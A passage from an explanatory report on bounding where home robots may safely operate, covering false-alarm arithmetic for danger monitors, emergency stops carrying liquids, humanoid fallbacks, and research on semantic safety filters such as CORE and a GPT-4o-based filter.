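A robot can choose safer movements if it first tests them in a perfect copy of the simulator. When Bolla gave the robot such a copy and two simple fallback motions, the share of safe runs on the long tasks rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. No real robot has a perfect copy of its kitchen. On a set of shorter tasks, Bolla shifted the positions of objects in the copy by a typical 2.35 mm. The robot could still use the copy to detect nearly all the dangerous movements, but it found a safe alternative only 61% of the time, down from 100%. The method was also slow. Dangerous decisions took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

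This is one author's work in simulation. The networks trained on few decisions in which the choice of movement mattered, so better data might improve the ranking. For now, a maker shouldn't count on a good danger detector to guide the robot to safety, and needs to prepare the robot's response beforehand.

### Nine true alarms and fifty false ones

Even when a monitor is much better than most of those above, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose the kitchen robot works through 1,000 episodes, and ten of them (1%) fall outside its domain. If the monitor detects 90% of exits and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other episodes, it will raise about nine correct alarms and 50 false ones.

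| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 10 | 9 |
| Inside the domain | 990 | about 50 |

Only nine of about 59 alarms are true, or 15%. At 20 jobs a day, the household would get one false alarm a day and a true one every five or six days. Many owners would start dismissing the alarms without looking, including the nine true ones.

If p is the share of episodes outside the domain, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

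share of alarms that are true = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When exits are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters most. Cutting it to 0.5% would leave about five false alarms, so roughly two in three alarms would be correct. But conformal calibration would need at least 199 successful runs to guarantee that rate, and the robot would probably miss more exits with the higher threshold.

Adding monitors increases false alarms if any one of them can raise the alarm. Three independent monitors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each give a combined rate of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If two monitors must agree, and both have the rates in the example and make their mistakes independently, the false alarms fall from 50 to between two and three, but the pair detects only 81% of exits. That may be acceptable when the risk is a scratched worktop, but when a child is within reach of a hot pan, the maker should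 accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer exits.

Direct measurements often do better in this calculation because a decent tilt sensor on a level floor, for example, should almost never report a steep slope. So it makes sense to measure every attribute the robot can measure well, and to use the policy's internal signals for the rest.

### What a monitor can't detect

Every monitor relies on the robot's sensor readings, so it gives the same output in any two situations that produce the same readings. A freshly waxed floor can look identical to a clean one. The policy's features can't distinguish the two either, because they are computed from the same images. The robot can measure wheel slip, but only after its wheels start slipping. The maker therefore has to treat wax like any other attribute the robot can't observe, for example by relying on the household to report it.

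A robot can see a dangerous connection between objects and still fail to recognize it. A monitor that only checks a list of permitted objects would miss the lamp cord caught on the pitcher in Tsai and colleagues' example. A monitor that looks for unusual features might miss it too, because cords often lie across tables. To detect the hazard, the robot would have to work out that pulling the lamp moves the pitcher, and Bolla's results suggest that current learned models are bad at predicting the effects of one particular movement. Pulling gently on the lamp as a test might reveal more than looking again.

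Slow changes are a different problem because no single day looks unusual. Xu and colleagues simulated a sudden knock that raised a camera by 10 cm, but a loose camera mount in a home might sag by a millimetre a week. If the rubber on the gripper loses 1% of its grip each month, it will have lost 21% after two years, but a monitor that compares each month with the last will never measure a change of more than 1%. Regular recalibration can hide the decline completely, because every new set of successful runs includes the latest wear, so the threshold rises as the gripper wears.

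A robot should compare its performance with a fixed reference instead of its own recent performance. Once a week, it could lift a standard weight and look at a printed pattern on its charging dock, then compare the results with those recorded when it left the factory.

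## What should the robot do once it is outside?

Applying the brakes and cutting the power usually makes a fixed industrial arm safe, but often isn't enough for a robot in a home. A two-legged robot without power can fall over even if its joints lock. A wheeled robot that stops suddenly can spill soup from the pan it is holding, and if it shuts down while cooking, the hob stays on.

A minimal risk condition for a home robot therefore has to cover more than the robot's body. The robot should be stable and not blocking the stairs, its load should rest on something solid, and anything it has switched on should be off or watched by someone. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for a humanoid in a factory-style task: standing upright with both feet on the ground and both arms in a set position. A robot could meet that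 definition while a hob it had turned on was still lit and unattended.

### Stopping with a container of water

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, measured how much the load affects an emergency stop. They had a Franka Emika Panda arm carry an open, 80 mm wide cylinder of water and triggered an emergency stop at two points in its movement. One controller braked as fast as it could without modelling the water. The other also tried to keep the water's surface within 5° of level relative to the container. The results below are for water 100 mm deep.

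| Movement when the stop began | Ordinary stop | Liquid-aware stop |
|---|---|---|
| Upward and sideways, about 0.49 m/s | 0.72 s, 21.3° tilt | 0.98 s, 5.3° tilt |
| Mostly downward, about 0.42 m/s | 0.69 s, 8.3° tilt | 0.70 s, 5.0° tilt |

Tsai and colleagues cite slightly different figures from the first version of this study: 0.73 seconds and 22.3° for the ordinary stop, and 0.87 seconds and 5.3° for the liquid-aware one. They also say the ordinary stop spilled the water. The revised study reports tilt angles but does not report a spill.

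A fuller container spills at a smaller tilt. If the surface stays flat, the water at the edge of an 80 mm container rises by 40 × tan θ millimetres, which is about 16 mm at 21.3° and 4 mm at 5.3°. The kitchen robot's domain allows liquid up to 1 cm below the rim, so an ordinary stop could spill a drink the robot is allowed to carry. Its maker would have to lower the fill limit or make the robot stop more gently.

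The gentler stop has to begin earlier, at least for some movements. In the first row of the table, it took 0.26 seconds longer. With steady braking from 0.49 metres a second, the container would travel about 24 cm instead of 18 cm. In the second row, the gentler stop took almost no extra time, so a fixed rule such as "brake more slowly when carrying liquid" would sometimes waste time the robot needs.

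To predict the tilt, Hynninen and Kyrki treat the liquid as a small pendulum hanging inside the container. Its length is

l = R / (ξ tanh(ξh / R)),

where R is the container's radius, h is the depth of the liquid and ξ is about 1.84. For the 80 mm cylinder, l is about 22 mm. Once the liquid is at least as deep as the radius, more depth changes l by only about 5%. A robot that can measure a cup's width therefore has most of what this model needs, though it still has to know how close the liquid is to the rim.

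Setting the length too short does limited harm. An error of 50% in that direction reduced the tilt to 3.9° and lengthened the stop by only 0.09 seconds, while setting it 50% too long raised the tilt to 7.7°. But the model suits cylinders and simple boxes better than mugs. The controller also treats every direction of movement as equally dangerous, so it could swing a drink towards somebody to avoid spilling it.

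### When a humanoid can still stop

A humanoid's emergency stop is itself a movement, and it can fail. Sun and colleagues define how likely it is to work from a given state x:

V(x) is the probability that a robot that begins its stop at x reaches its minimal risk condition in the time allowed, without a fall or forbidden collision.

Researchers recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They then replayed moments from those recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one, and trained a network on the outcomes. On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the states from which the stop would fail and 70.0% of those from which it would work.

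Picking up and putting down objects was riskier than walking because, although the robot's legs were still, its arms could hit something on their way to the final pose. This is a problem for a home robot, which spends much of its time with its arms over tables and inside cupboards.

In simulation, increasing the floor's friction also cut the share of unstoppable states that the network recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet gripped so well that it tipped over them. A fallback has to work outside the domain, where the robot will use it, so if a wet floor triggers the stop, evidence from dry floors is not enough.

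Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2, a reliability grade for industrial safety functions, because it can recognise more than 99% of unstoppable states. That result came from a simulation in which the network, at the same setting, also rejected 38% of stoppable states. Prather and Keller explain that SIL grades rest on dangerous failures per hour, which they consider a poor measure of balance. The SIL 2 claim needs much more evidence than a test of this kind.

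Sometimes it is better for the robot to fall on purpose. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid tries to stop upright only if two learned estimates both indicate that it can. Otherwise its joints go into a damping mode, which resists movement as the robot goes down. In 179,650 simulated stops, starting from poses and speeds taken from recordings of people, the robot ended up standing 96.4% of the time. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second, and the limit for stopping upright was around 2 to 3 metres a second.

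The combined rule is cautious. It wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If both figures describe the same set of simulated stops, the rule approved only about two-thirds of the stops that would have worked, and the robot fell unnecessarily in the rest. Those extra falls might be acceptable behind a barrier, but not beside a toddler. The stop controller also receives no information about what the robot is holding, so a stop that kept the robot upright but spilled the soup it was carrying would count as a success.

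### Levels of emergency-stop behaviour

Prather and Keller give these example levels for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column is invented.

| Level | Behaviour | Humanoid holding a pan of soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power immediately | Robot and pan fall |
| 1 | Uses brakes to take energy out of its movement | Keeps hold of the pan but may topple |
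| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Takes up less space but spills the soup |
| 3 | Observes its surroundings, then moves to a safe state that deals with the hazard | Puts the pan on the worktop and stands still |
| 3-1 | Does the same, with enough reserve power to finish after the main supply fails | Puts the pan down even if the battery fails |
| 4 | Always works in such a way that a failure or power loss won't endanger people or protected objects | Never carries the pan where a collapse could hurt somebody |

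Most of a home robot's jobs seem to need at least Level 3, since at lower levels the robot does nothing about its load. But Level 3 conflicts with a requirement that Prather and Keller find in most safety standards, that a stop must introduce no new hazards. The extra movement of putting a pan on the worktop could burn someone standing there.

Level 4 restricts the robot's ordinary work, so a maker could include it in the operational design domain. The level would be very hard to meet for a two-legged robot that helps people out of chairs, because the person has to be close enough for the robot to fall on them.

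The scale grades a robot by the highest level it can reach. A buyer also needs to know which faults the robot handles at that level, because a Level 3 robot might still cut its own power when its main computer crashes.

### Choosing a response

Most domain exits are less urgent than an emergency stop, and the robot has several possible responses.

| Response | When it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
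| Refuse before starting | The robot can check the conditions in advance | The job doesn't get done |
| Slow down | The danger comes from the robot's own speed | The robot spends longer near the hazard |
| Put the load down | A clear, stable surface is within reach | Extra movement; somebody else may reach the load |
| Retreat | The route is clear and the load is secure | The robot may leave a hob or tap unattended |
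| Ask the user | A competent person is nearby and the problem can wait | Interruptions and wrong answers |
| Call a remote operator | The problem can wait, and the robot can make itself safe if the link fails | Delay, staff time and loss of privacy |

Refusing is the safest of these options if the robot hasn't started, because it isn't holding anything. Once it is moving, it also has to deal with anything it is carrying. If a new request arrives while the robot is holding a drink, Tsai and colleagues want it to secure the drink first, whether or not it accepts the request.

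The robot will often need several responses in a row. When the bulb fails and the light drops to 90 lux, the kitchen robot could slow down, put the cup on the table and then ask somebody to turn on another light. The order is important because the robot should reach a minimal risk condition before it asks or calls anyone. A robot holding a hot pan over the edge of the table hasn't reached one.

### Asking for help

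A robot that asks about everything is a nuisance, so researchers have looked for ways to decide when a question is worth asking. In KnowNo (2023), an early example by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, a language model proposes several possible next steps. Conformal calibration, the method described earlier for alarms, then selects a set of them that should include the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if the set contains only one step and asks a person if it contains more. For example, if someone told it to "put the bowl away" and there were two bowls on the table, it would ask which one.

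This rule deals with ambiguous requests, which are a different problem from dangerous ones. "Put the power bank on the hob" is dangerous but clear, so a robot using the rule might have no reason to ask.

In their 2026 paper, Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot ask about physical facts instead. If it can't see whether the lamp's cord runs through the pitcher's handle, it should look from another angle and, if it still can't tell, ask the user. It should leave the lamp alone until it has an answer. They also want robots to distinguish between the people who answer. A guest may ask for things from rooms the homeowner has left open, but can't give the robot permission to enter a room the homeowner has barred. By the same reasoning, a six-year-old's "yes" shouldn't count as evidence that a mug is cool enough to carry. The paper reports no experiments on these proposals.

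### Calling a remote operator

A remote operator can recognise an object that confuses the robot, but only while the network link works. Brettin and colleagues found a gap in how SAE's J3016 definitions for road vehicles cover the loss of that link. Under J3016, a vehicle needs a fallback when it leaves its domain or has a relevant failure. If the link drops while an operator is steering a car outside its domain, neither condition is met, because the car has already left and the lost link doesn't count as a relevant failure. J3016 instead classes the response as a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, which is distinct from reaching a minimal risk condition.

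Their rule about minimal risk conditions, described earlier, closes the gap. Adapted to robots, it becomes

teleoperation domain = { s : from s, the robot can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the operator }.

The quality of the network then affects how often the robot gets help, but not whether it is safe. An operator could help a wheeled robot identify a strange bowl on the table, because the robot can stand still if the picture freezes. The operator could steer a humanoid downstairs with a basket of laundry only if the robot could steady itself on every step without help. A monitor like the one that Sun and colleagues trained could do part of the checking that the robot is able to do this.

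Brettin and colleagues also insist that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings isn't a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. By that standard, a robot that curls up regardless of what is nearby (Level 2 above) wouldn't be performing one.

### Is there enough time?

A response is useful only if the robot can finish it before somebody gets hurt:

t_detect + t_decide + t_manoeuvre < t_harm.

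Tsai and colleagues measure the delay from a change in the world to a change in the robot's movement. If a policy has already sent half a second of commands to the motors and nothing can override them, that half-second counts toward the delay.

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a mug of tea at 0.5 metres a second. The mug's surface is 55 °C and the tea is 12 mm below the rim. A child walks towards it at 1 metre a second, and can grab the mug or be splashed once she is within 50 cm. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect her and 0.1 to decide. The stopping times are from the first row of the water experiment, and we assume the robot needs another 2 seconds to put the mug down out of her reach. A real maker would have to measure all of these on its own robot. The time to harm accounts for the distance the robot travels while braking.

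| Child first detected at | Response | Time needed | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Gentle stop | 1.28 s | 2.1 s | In time |
| 3 m | Gentle stop, then put the mug down | 3.28 s | 2.1 s | Too late |
| 2 m | Ordinary stop | 1.02 s | 1.2 s | In time, but the tea may spill |
| 2 m | Gentle stop | 1.28 s | 1.1 s | Too late |

The domain bans children within 3 metres of anything this hot, so the robot leaves its domain when the child is 3 metres away. It can stop without spilling, but the child reaches it 0.8 seconds later, while it is still holding the hot mug. To put the mug down in time, it would have to detect her at about 4.2 metres. The 3-metre limit is therefore too short, and the maker could only have found that out by working through the robot's response as well as the hazard. Driving more slowly would barely help, because the robot spends most of the time putting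 the mug down while the child keeps walking.

If the kitchen door is 2 metres from the robot's route and a child could come through it at any moment, neither stop is good enough, so the robot has to act before it sees anybody. It could wait for the tea to cool or refuse to carry it while the door is open.

### When the robot may resume

The robot shouldn't pick the mug up again just because it can no longer see the child. As with the paint-stained cloth, it needs evidence that the danger has gone. Tsai and colleagues would accept a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model. The robot might see the child leave and the door close behind her, or it might search the room. A person who presses "resume" in an app confirms only that they want the job done, which isn't evidence that a wet floor has dried.

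The robot also can't assume that its old plan still holds. During the interruption, somebody may have moved the lamp whose cord the robot had already checked. The robot should check the rest of the job against the domain as though it were a new request, including the temperature of a mug that has been standing for ten minutes. Its list of unfinished actions has to survive a restart, because a hob that was on before the robot lost power is still on when the robot restarts.

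A robot that has left its operational design domain should not always resume work when its surroundings return to normal. After a fall, a dropped load or a sensor fault, the problem may be in the robot itself, and normal conditions in the kitchen don't show that its gripper still works. It should stay out of service until it passes a test, such as lifting a standard weight at its dock, or until someone inspects it.

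## Can an ordinary home be bounded at all?

The kitchen robot's domain ends whenever a child or pet comes within a metre, which could happen every few minutes in a household with a toddler and a dog. A maker can write a domain for a home, but the argument that nobody can bound an ordinary home combines two worries. The robot might spend too little time inside the domain to be worth buying, and it might still meet dangers inside the domain that the writer never thought of.

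1. A home robot has to be useful in homes as people actually live in them.
2. In those homes, children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal.
3. Many dangers there depend on what things are and how they relate, and nobody can list all the rules in advance.
4. Testing can't complete the list, because much of the danger may come from events too rare to turn up in a test.

If all four are true, no written set of conditions is both wide enough to be useful and safe throughout.

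### Children, pets and clutter as the baseline

In the IEEE Spectrum interview that Robotics Center reposted, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues for the first two premises. He thinks a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid. Makers could narrow its domain until the home resembled a factory, but this would make the robot less useful.

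A robot with a narrower operating domain is less useful but can still be worth having. Robot vacuums have sold for decades despite their narrow limits, and a family whose children are at school until three might be happy with a robot that works only in the mornings. Lee's objection is strongest for older people, whom he describes as often the main intended users of care robots. When a vulnerable person lives alone with the robot, it can't wait until she is out to do its work.

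Lee also points out that people react to a robot, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. A toddler who ignores the dishwasher may come running when a robot starts loading it. The robot can still measure its distance from her, but its maker can't predict from studying the family before the robot arrives how often she will come too close.

An operational design domain that describes people also depends on whom its writers treat as normal, and Lee asks whose gait should set the baseline. A robot that expects people to step aside within two seconds suits most 30-year-olds but not someone with a walking frame. Lee says older adults are not systematically represented in the groups shaping the revision of ISO 13482, which is now close to approval.

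### A list of rules that nobody can finish

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) supports the third premise. It sorts the risks into contextual hazards, misalignment (behaviour that goes against people's values even when the user means well) and adversarial actors. It divides contextual hazards into physical ones and semantic ones, which depend on what things mean. This table lists the paper's examples and what a written domain could do about each.

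| Risk | Example | What a domain could do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazard | The robot falls or drops something | Limit the floor, load and distance to people |
| Semantic hazard | It leaves a blanket on a space heater | Ban the combinations somebody has listed |
| Misalignment | It grips a bag of crisps so hard that it crushes them | Limit the force for each kind of object |
| Adversarial actor | Somebody edits a warning sign out of its camera images | Very little, if the monitor uses the same images |

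Engineers can describe physical safety as staying out of an unsafe set of positions, speeds and forces. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to describe safety that depends on meaning in this way, and "infeasible" to enumerate the long tail of semantic rules. They offer no proof, but a rough count supports them. A home with 500 kinds of object has 124,750 possible pairs and about 20.7 million possible groups of three, such as the lamp, cord and pitcher.

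Suppose the maker lets the robot handle only 20 of those kinds of object. They form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a team could review. But the robot moves these objects around a home that contains the other 480 kinds, and about 2.4 million groups of three include at least one permitted object.

General rules can cover many combinations. "Put nothing flammable on a heat source" covers blankets, newspapers and tea towels, for example. But the robot then has to recognise that a blanket can burn and that the white box under the window is a heater, so a shorter list of rules makes its job harder.

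### Koopman's heavy tail

The fourth premise comes from work on self-driving cars. Koopman (2018) imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and developers who test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
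| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Seen in a billion miles | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1% of them |
| After the fixes | With luck, no surprises left | One every 1.01 million miles |

Both cars start with the same accident record. After a billion miles of testing, 99,000 kinds of surprise remain for the second car, and it is almost exactly as dangerous as before. Koopman warns in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that such a distribution of surprises could make it impossible to rely on a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

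The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that homes have a heavy tail. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. A real home probably has some common surprises as well as many rare ones, so early fixes would help more than they do in the second column. The maker still needs a way to tell which column better matches real homes.

### Measuring how open a home is

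The Good-Turing estimate offers one. Suppose a maker records 10,000 episodes of robots working in homes and sorts them into types of situation. If 300 types occurred exactly once, the chance that the next episode will be of a new type is about

300 / 10,000 = 3%.

Any one of the 10,000 episodes could have come last, and it would then have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the record. That is true of 300 episodes, or 3%. At 20 jobs a day, a household would therefore meet a new type about four times a week.

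The estimate gives different results for the two cars in Koopman's example. After a billion miles, each has had about 1,000 surprises. The first car has met almost every kind of surprise several times, so the chance that its next one is of a new kind is close to zero. For the second car, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises were of kinds it had met only once, so the estimated chance is 99%.

The result depends heavily on how the maker defines a type. The counts here are invented.

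| How the maker sorts the same 10,000 episodes | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| By skill, such as carrying or wiping | 1 | 0.01% |
| By skill, object and who is nearby | 300 | 3% |
| Also by colour, lighting and position of the furniture | 9,000 | 90% |

A maker who wants a flattering figure can choose broad types, so somebody else should set the definitions before the recording starts. A sensible rule would give two episodes the same type if the same precautions would keep people safe in both, so a mug's temperature would matter but not its colour. However, the rule only works for known differences. Before anyone has thought of caught cords, the maker would count the lamp tied to the pitcher as just another lamp, and the estimate would miss it.

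The estimate also assumes that the future will resemble the record, so it wouldn't change on the day a family brought a baby home. Even 10,000 episodes from one flat are weak evidence about the house next door. To estimate novelty in a new home, the maker should record many homes and count the episodes whose type occurred in only one home.

Most new situations will be harmless. If one in 200 is dangerous, a robot in the household above will encounter a dangerous new one about once every 11 months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the robot responds, which the estimate doesn't cover.

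### Narrower tasks, surveyed homes and gradual release

A maker could accept that rooms vary and limit the robot's job instead. A robot that only folds laundry needs far fewer rules than one that takes any request. The director of robotics programmes at a South Korean state agency told the news site ZDNet Korea in January 2026 that everyday life is the hardest setting to enter, and that he expects single-function humanoids to come first.

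But limiting a robot to a narrow task doesn't control what is nearby, as the earlier example of putting mugs away showed. Task lists also tend to grow, and if a warehouse's list grows, a family's will too. After Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit had worked in logistics for over a year, one of the company's safety engineers said in a talk that customers' work had turned out less structured than expected, ZDNet Korea reported. Digit had to learn to stack surplus goods to one side as well as move them.

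Another possibility is to survey and approve each home. An installer could measure the gaps and slopes, mark the stairs, register the hand-painted bowl and ask about allergies. Only this reply would supply facts that no camera can see. It would also give a household something like a factory's integrator.

An approval describes the home only on the day of the visit. It lapses when somebody buys a rug or invites a cousin with a nut allergy, and the family may not think to report either. Approvals also take a lot of labor. At two hours a visit, 10,000 homes would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for eleven people, before any repeat visits. The robot could repeat the measurements itself before each job, so the installer could spend the time gathering facts about people.

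A maker could also start with a narrow domain and widen it as evidence comes in, as Beekes proposes for delivery robots. The engineer from Agility recommends the same for workplaces, where robots would move from enclosed work cells to shared spaces and then to close contact with people. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how a developer can argue for safety without having seen every rare event. The developer watches aggressively for unusual situations and near misses, and responds to each before something similar causes a serious accident.

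A small trial can look safe because it is small. Suppose one kind of accident happens once in 100 million jobs. A pilot of 100 robots doing 20 jobs a day each would have one about every 137 years, while a fleet of 100,000 would have one about every 50 days. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, makes the same point about cars, drawing on Koopman. A maker should therefore expand both the fleet and the domain in stages.

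Koopman and colleagues add that such an argument has to deal with edge cases that occur together, as many would in homes. In the last week of December, thousands of robots would encounter candles, wrapping paper and visiting children at once, leaving no time to learn from the first near miss. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" but wants more serious attention to how well it works. It helps only if the robot detects that it needs assistance, and in December all the robots might request it on the same evening.

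### What limits on force, speed, load and heat miss

A maker can limit how much harm the robot could do instead of predicting situations. If the robot can't lift more than a kilogram, move faster than 0.3 metres a second, press hard or hold anything above 45 °C, many unforeseen accidents will be minor. These limits are the most dependable of the replies because they don't require the robot to understand the room. They also rule out useful work, such as helping somebody out of a chair.

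Some of the worst household dangers need no force or heat from the robot at all. These examples come from Sinha and colleagues.

| What the robot does | What it would need to know |
|---|---|
| Cleans with bleach and ammonia | What is in each bottle, and what is already in the sink |
| Serves peanuts to a guest | That the guest is allergic |
| Hands a whole blueberry to a one-year-old | Her age, and that she will probably put it in her mouth |
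| Leaves a blanket on a space heater | That the heater may come on later |
| Pours spoiled milk | How it smells |

A robot could do all five gently, slowly and at room temperature. Sinha and colleagues observe that the delay between mistake and harm tends to be longer for semantic hazards. The blanket might catch fire an hour after the robot left the room, when every reading from its own body is normal.

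Banning whole categories would catch most of these. A robot that may not touch food, medicines, cleaning chemicals or anything that produces heat can still do laundry and tidy up, which seems a sensible tradeoff for a first product. But the robot can still touch banned substances while doing permitted tasks. If it clears plates, it will get peanut butter on its gripper, and it may then pick up an allergic child's cup.

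Telling a language model the rules isn't a dependable substitute. SPOC, a test of household task planning described in ZDNet Korea's *피지컬 AI 로봇, 단 한 번 실수해도 아웃*, covers fire, overflowing water, breakage, injury and food contamination. A plan fails if it contains a single violation. Models small enough to run on the robot rarely met the test's safety requirements, even when given explicit safety instructions.

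### Promising protections instead of conditions

Tsai and colleagues propose open-world safety, in which a robot should keep stated protections in unfamiliar situations, even when it can't do the task. For example, a maker would promise that the robot won't spill a hot drink on anyone, even if somebody moves a chair into its path or the floor is more slippery than expected. An operational design domain can already include prohibited outcomes, but under open-world safety the protections also apply outside the domain.

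They distinguish two properties of a protection. It is valid if the constraints the robot is following express what safety requires in the current situation, given what has happened before. It is viable if the robot can still satisfy those constraints.

The lamp whose cord has caught on a pitcher shows how each can fail. The protection is that the pitcher must not fall. Suppose the robot translates this into "keep the arm 10 cm away from the pitcher". That constraint isn't valid, because the robot can obey it and still drag the pitcher off the table by the cord. When the robot notices the cord, it can correct its rules by adding a second constraint, "move the lamp no further than the slack allows".

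The robot may have noticed too late to satisfy its constraints, though. If the lamp is already in the air and the cord is tight, stopping abruptly keeps the cord under tension. The robot needs to lower the lamp towards the pitcher, onto a free patch of table. If somebody has just put a plate there, the constraints are still valid, but the robot may have no way to satisfy them.

Validity can also lapse, for example if somebody moves the lamp after the robot has checked its cord.

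Tsai and colleagues suggest testing this with pairs of scenes in which the request, the lamp and the pitcher stay the same and only the route of the cord changes. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times isn't protecting the pitcher, however often it succeeds. If it leaves the lamp alone and the pitcher stays up, it has failed the task but protected the pitcher. They also want evaluators to count unnecessary refusals separately.

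This is a more honest promise for a home than a list of conditions the family can't maintain, but it doesn't remove the boundary. Tsai and colleagues assume that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely, and that faulty software can't bypass the safety mechanism. Those assumptions define a domain of their own:

{ s : in s, the robot can sense the danger and still has time and a way to avoid it }.

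The limits now describe the robot's abilities instead of the furniture. An odourless spill or a child who appears half a metre away may fall outside them even in a tidy kitchen. Somebody also has to state each protection in a form the robot can apply, so an allergy nobody has mentioned remains a danger. Tsai and colleagues report no tests of the approach, and they regard a narrower deployment envelope as complementary to it. A maker could use both by defining a domain for the tasks it vouches for and keeping the protections active outside that domain.

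### A robot arm that won't carry water over a laptop

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built parts of such a system in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. They fitted a Franka arm with a semantic safety filter, which checks every movement command and changes any that would break a common-sense rule. The filter first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images. OpenAI's GPT-4o then takes the names of the object in the gripper and the objects in the scene, and labels which positions are unsafe. For example, software marks off the space above a laptop when the arm is holding a cup of water, but leaves it open when the arm is holding a dry sponge.

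The filter represents each forbidden region by a number h, which is positive outside the region and zero at its edge. The movement has to satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is how fast h is changing and α is a function that shrinks to zero at the edge. The gripper can therefore approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. In one demonstration, the researchers used α = h² normally and α = h²/4 for extra caution, which cuts the permitted rate of approach to a quarter.

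A person steered the arm through 40 recorded trajectories. When the arm carried a cup of water near some books, it broke a rule 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, the arm broke no rules in any of the 40 trajectories. In a real kitchen, where learned policies controlled the arm, the semantic filter also kept it from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

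The score of zero may overstate safety, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that GPT-4o had generated. Dangers it failed to identify wouldn't have counted. In a separate test, GPT-4o found 99% of more than 50 rules written by people, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. The team had adjusted its prompts until accuracy on a validation set was good enough, so the 99% may be too high for an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot that followed the unnecessary rules would also take some needless detours.

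The filter penalises tilting a cup but, unlike with its other rules, does not forbid it, because a strict ban could leave the robot with no movement that satisfies every rule. The scenes were mapped beforehand, and nothing in them moved unless the robot moved it. Brunke and colleagues leave moving surroundings, which in a home means people and pets, to future work.

### CORE's 30 runs on a quadruped

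Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, removed the need for a map. Their system, CORE, works out rules from camera images as the robot moves. A vision-language model takes an image and produces statements such as "around the wet-floor sign is unsafe". A second model finds the sign in the image, depth measurements place it on a grid of 20 cm squares, and a filter like the one above keeps the robot out of the unsafe squares.

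The researchers compared four sources of rules in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. They gave the robot 30 runs with a dangerous goal, such as a spot behind a line of traffic cones, and 30 with a safe one.

| Source of the rules | Dangerous runs prevented | Safe runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules for that place, supplied beforehand | 96.6% | 100% |
| CORE, from the camera | 93.3% | 96.6% |
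| General rules that a language model wrote beforehand | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The third row supports Sinha and colleagues, since general rules written without seeing the place prevented very little, though a careful safety engineer might have written better ones. But the first row supports surveying each home, because correct local rules did slightly better than CORE.

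The team then ran CORE on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), failing in two of the 15 dangerous runs and two of the 15 safe ones. In one failure, the model was too cautious and blocked a safe route. In the other three, CORE missed something or put the boundary in the wrong place. The filter enforced every correctly placed boundary, so the failures were of validity, in Tsai and colleagues' terms.

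Fifteen dangerous runs is a very small sample, especially since they were three tasks repeated five times each. Even if the runs were independent, a system that prevented 13 of 15 failures could have a true prevention rate of only about 60%. CORE's vision-language model also took an average of 4.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, during which the kitchen robot could travel about 2.5 metres. Some of the simulated failures happened because the correct rule arrived too late to prevent them.

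Ravichandran and colleagues derive a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will stay out of danger, provided their estimate of how well the model detects hazards is right. A home robot making 20 journeys a day could meet that guarantee and still enter a danger zone twice a day. They acknowledge that CORE uses an average error rate and doesn't account for how confident the model is about each image, and that its rules cover places but not changes over time. CORE also assumes that the robot detects a danger zone before entering it, so the guarantee doesn't cover a child dropping a glass at the robot's feet.

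### Why workplaces are easier to bound

Agility's engineer recommends starting in industry, where employers can control access and train workers. Because managers also control the layout, someone can keep each building as its operational design domain describes it.

Even so, requiring a boundary isn't enough to prevent deaths. South Korean rules normally require a fence around industrial robots, yet accidents with them killed an average of about three people a year over the past decade, according to a safety specialist at a law firm whose talk ZDNet Korea reported. The figure has been rising for three years.

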